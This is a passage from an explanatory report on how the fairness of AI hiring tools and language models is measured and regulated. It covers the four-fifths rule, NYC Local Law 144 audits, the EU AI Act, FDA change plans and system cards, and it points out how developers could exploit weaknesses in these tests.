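| Selection rate | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 50% |

The tool passes because the selection rates are equal, even though it does no better than chance for group B. A tool that made no mistakes could still fail if a much smaller share of one group were qualified.

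Failing the ratio test does not by itself make a tool illegal. The employer can defend the tool with a validity study showing that it measures something the job requires. The guidelines say the study should include a search for alternatives with less adverse impact. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact, which is similar to choosing the most balanced model on the Pareto frontier. The assessment of a tool therefore depends partly on what other tools could achieve, which the ratio alone does not measure.

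### The constitutional objection

In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it considered the guidelines unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the opinion behind the announcement, calls the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". It argues that almost every hiring procedure affects some groups more than others, so employers liable for such differences will make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits.

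The opinion's main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. Keeping the results risked a lawsuit, but discarding them would deny promotions to people who had earned them. The department discarded them, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. Discarding the results also looks like levelling down, because it took promotions from some firefighters without giving them to others.

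In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) defends the existing law and argues that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. On this view, the main legal question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires.

The two sides disagree mainly about what should follow from a bad ratio. Under the guidelines, the employer must show that the tool is valid. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that it is valid and require the person suing to prove both that the tool caused the difference and that an equally effective alternative exists. Suppose one tool judges 80% of applicants correctly and has a ratio of 70%, while another judges 79% correctly and has a ratio of 90%. Under the guidelines, the second tool is preferable if the one-point difference in accuracy is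 too small to matter. Under the Office's opinion, the employer could keep the first tool as long as the second's effectiveness or cost was reasonably debatable.

The objection is weaker against a test based on the ratio of the groups' accuracies. A developer can pass that test by reducing the tool's errors on the group with lower accuracy, without changing how many people the tool selects from each group.

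### What is still in force

One by one, federal agencies have been withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed them from the rules for federal hiring, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. HR Daily Advisor reports that the Labor Department rescinded its regulations containing the guidelines, effective 26 October.

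The EEOC planned to rescind its own version in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had reached the White House for review by October. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule remains in the EEOC's guidelines through December 2026.

Title VII itself has not changed. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims over unequal effects, and employers can still defend a tool as necessary for the job. But employers would lose the official method for proving that necessity, as the National Law Review explains.

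### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose the same ratio, a measure of balance, but leaves candidates, courts and the public to judge it. Employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described these duties as current in August, with daily penalties for violations. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. It sets no minimum, so an employer whose ratio is 0.3 can comply by publishing it.

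For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity in whom the employer selects. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each scores above the median, but the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, who all belong to one group. The published ratio would be 1, although nobody from the other group gets an interview.

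The rule includes an invented audit of 2,571 applicants. The lowest ratio in it depends on how finely the auditor divides them:

| Groups compared | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.98 |
| Seven racial and ethnic categories | 0.84 |
| The 14 combinations of both | 0.79 |

The 0.79 is the ratio for a group of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected seven. Selecting one more would raise their ratio to 0.90. The next-lowest ratio is 0.806, for Black men, and selecting one fewer of the 226 men in that group would push it below 0.8. A fixed threshold is therefore unreliable when numbers are small, because one selection can move a group above or below it.

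To limit this problem, auditors may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify doing so and still report the group's size and selection rate. However, a ratio's reliability depends on the number of people in the group, not their share of the data. In the rule's other example, which has 168 applicants, a group of four is too large to exclude, while an auditor with 100,000 applicants could exclude a group of 1,900.

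The audit of 2,571 people also leaves out 250 others whose sex or race is unknown, and it includes fewer than 250 Black men. If 100 of the people left out were Black men whom the tool had rejected, the ratio for Black men would be 0.56 instead of 0.81. The employer has to publish how many people were left out for this reason, but readers cannot tell how including them would change the result.

An employer may also rely on data pooled from several employers, if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each use a tool on 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them select 40 of each, and the tenth selects 40 men and 20 women. The pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95, and the tenth employer can publish that figure although its own ratio is 0.5.

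DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance checks. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate, and that the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

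### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and medical diagnosis, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It sets no numerical minimum and does not apply the requirement to each group separately. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to describe, when appropriate, its performance for the specific groups it is meant to serve. Providers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

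The Act therefore gives customers some of the figures they need to run their own floor or balance test, but it sets no minimum score for a group and no limit on the gap between groups. These provisions do not cover a general-purpose chatbot unless someone uses it in a high-risk system.

The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The dates in the original text may therefore no longer apply.

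### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to a no-regression test. Under its guidance on "predetermined change control plans", a manufacturer can describe future changes to an AI device when first seeking authorisation and, if the FDA accepts the plan, make them later without a new application. The manufacturer has to explain in the plan how it will test each change, and the plan includes an assessment that compares the changed device with the original. The guidance also recommends test data that represent the intended patients, including by sex, age and race.

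This guidance is not binding, and each plan sets its own criteria for accepting a change. It matters a lot which groups those criteria cover. If a plan requires only that overall recall not fall, recall could drop from 80% to 70% for a group with 5% of the patients, as long as it rose by about half a point for everyone else. Requiring that recall not fall for any group would block the change.

### What developers publish

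Developers of large language models describe new releases in documents called system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, listed the model's scores on a general-knowledge test translated into more than a dozen languages, next to those of an earlier model, o3. A reader could apply all three fairness criteria to those scores, using o3 in place of the reference policy.

Anthropic's documentation for developers has given each language's score as a percentage of the English score. This suits a ratio test, but it can hide levelling down. If a model scores 90 in English and 72 in Yoruba, Yoruba is at 80%. If a new model scores 80 in English and the same 72 in Yoruba, Yoruba's figure rises to 90%, although neither language has improved.

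Developers have also reported results on BBQ, the test of stereotypes described earlier, but those results cannot stand in for scores by user group.

### What an auditor needs

All of these tests need group labels. The prompt usually supplies the label for languages and task domains, but someone has to collect demographic labels, and that may become harder in US employment. Local Law 144 takes its categories from the EEO-1, a federal form on which larger employers report how many workers they have by sex, race and ethnicity. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the vote was 2 to 1 and that the agency considers the data unnecessary for enforcing the law.

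The form covers employees, not applicants, so abolishing it would not directly remove the data that hiring audits use, but it would leave the city's rule defined by a form that no longer exists. A separate EEOC proposal would end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity. This could do more harm to audits because those records show whom a tool rejected.

A no-regression test also needs the old model or its answers to the same questions. If a developer retires a model without keeping either, nobody else can run the test. Testing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor independently tests 20 groups whose true scores have not changed, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group's score will appear to have dropped.

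The achieved fraction is the only measure that requires the best score for each group, and none of the rules described here requires developers to estimate that score. An auditor who cannot train a model for each group could instead use the best score that any model of similar size achieves for that group. The nearest legal equivalent is the guidelines' search for less harmful alternatives, although that search compares whole procedures.

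### How to pass without serving groups better

The simplest way for a developer to meet a minimum score for every group is to merge groups. Suppose a group contains speakers of two languages, with equal numbers of questions in each, and the model scores 80 in one language and 40 in the other. The model passes a floor of 60 if the developer reports the languages together, but fails if it reports them separately. Splitting groups can also help a developer pass, if the resulting groups are small enough for an auditor to leave out.

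The result also depends on whether a test measures accuracy or errors. A model with 95% accuracy for one group and 80% for another passes a four-fifths test of accuracy, although it gives the second group wrong answers four times as often. A minimum score is even easier to meet, because easier questions raise every group's score without any change to the model.

In hiring, selection rates can also be compared for a single tool or for the whole process. Suppose an AI screen advances 60% of men and 30% of women, and interviewers then hire 20% of the men they see and 40% of the women. Women pass the screen at half the rate of men, but 12% of each group get a job. Under the "bottom line" provision of the EEOC guidelines, federal agencies would not usually examine the screen. The screen could still be unlawful, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an equal final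 result does not excuse a discriminatory step in the process.

The result of a no-regression test depends on the reference model. If the last release scored 80 for group A and 40 for group B, and the one before it scored 70 and 35, a new model that scores 75 and 38 is worse for both groups than the last release but passes against the older one. Comparing each release with its immediate predecessor avoids this problem, but if the test allows a 2-point margin for noise, group A's score could fall from 80 to 60 over ten releases that all pass. Also comparing each release with a fixed early release would reveal the decline, provided that the developer chooses that early release and the groups before seeing the new model's scores.
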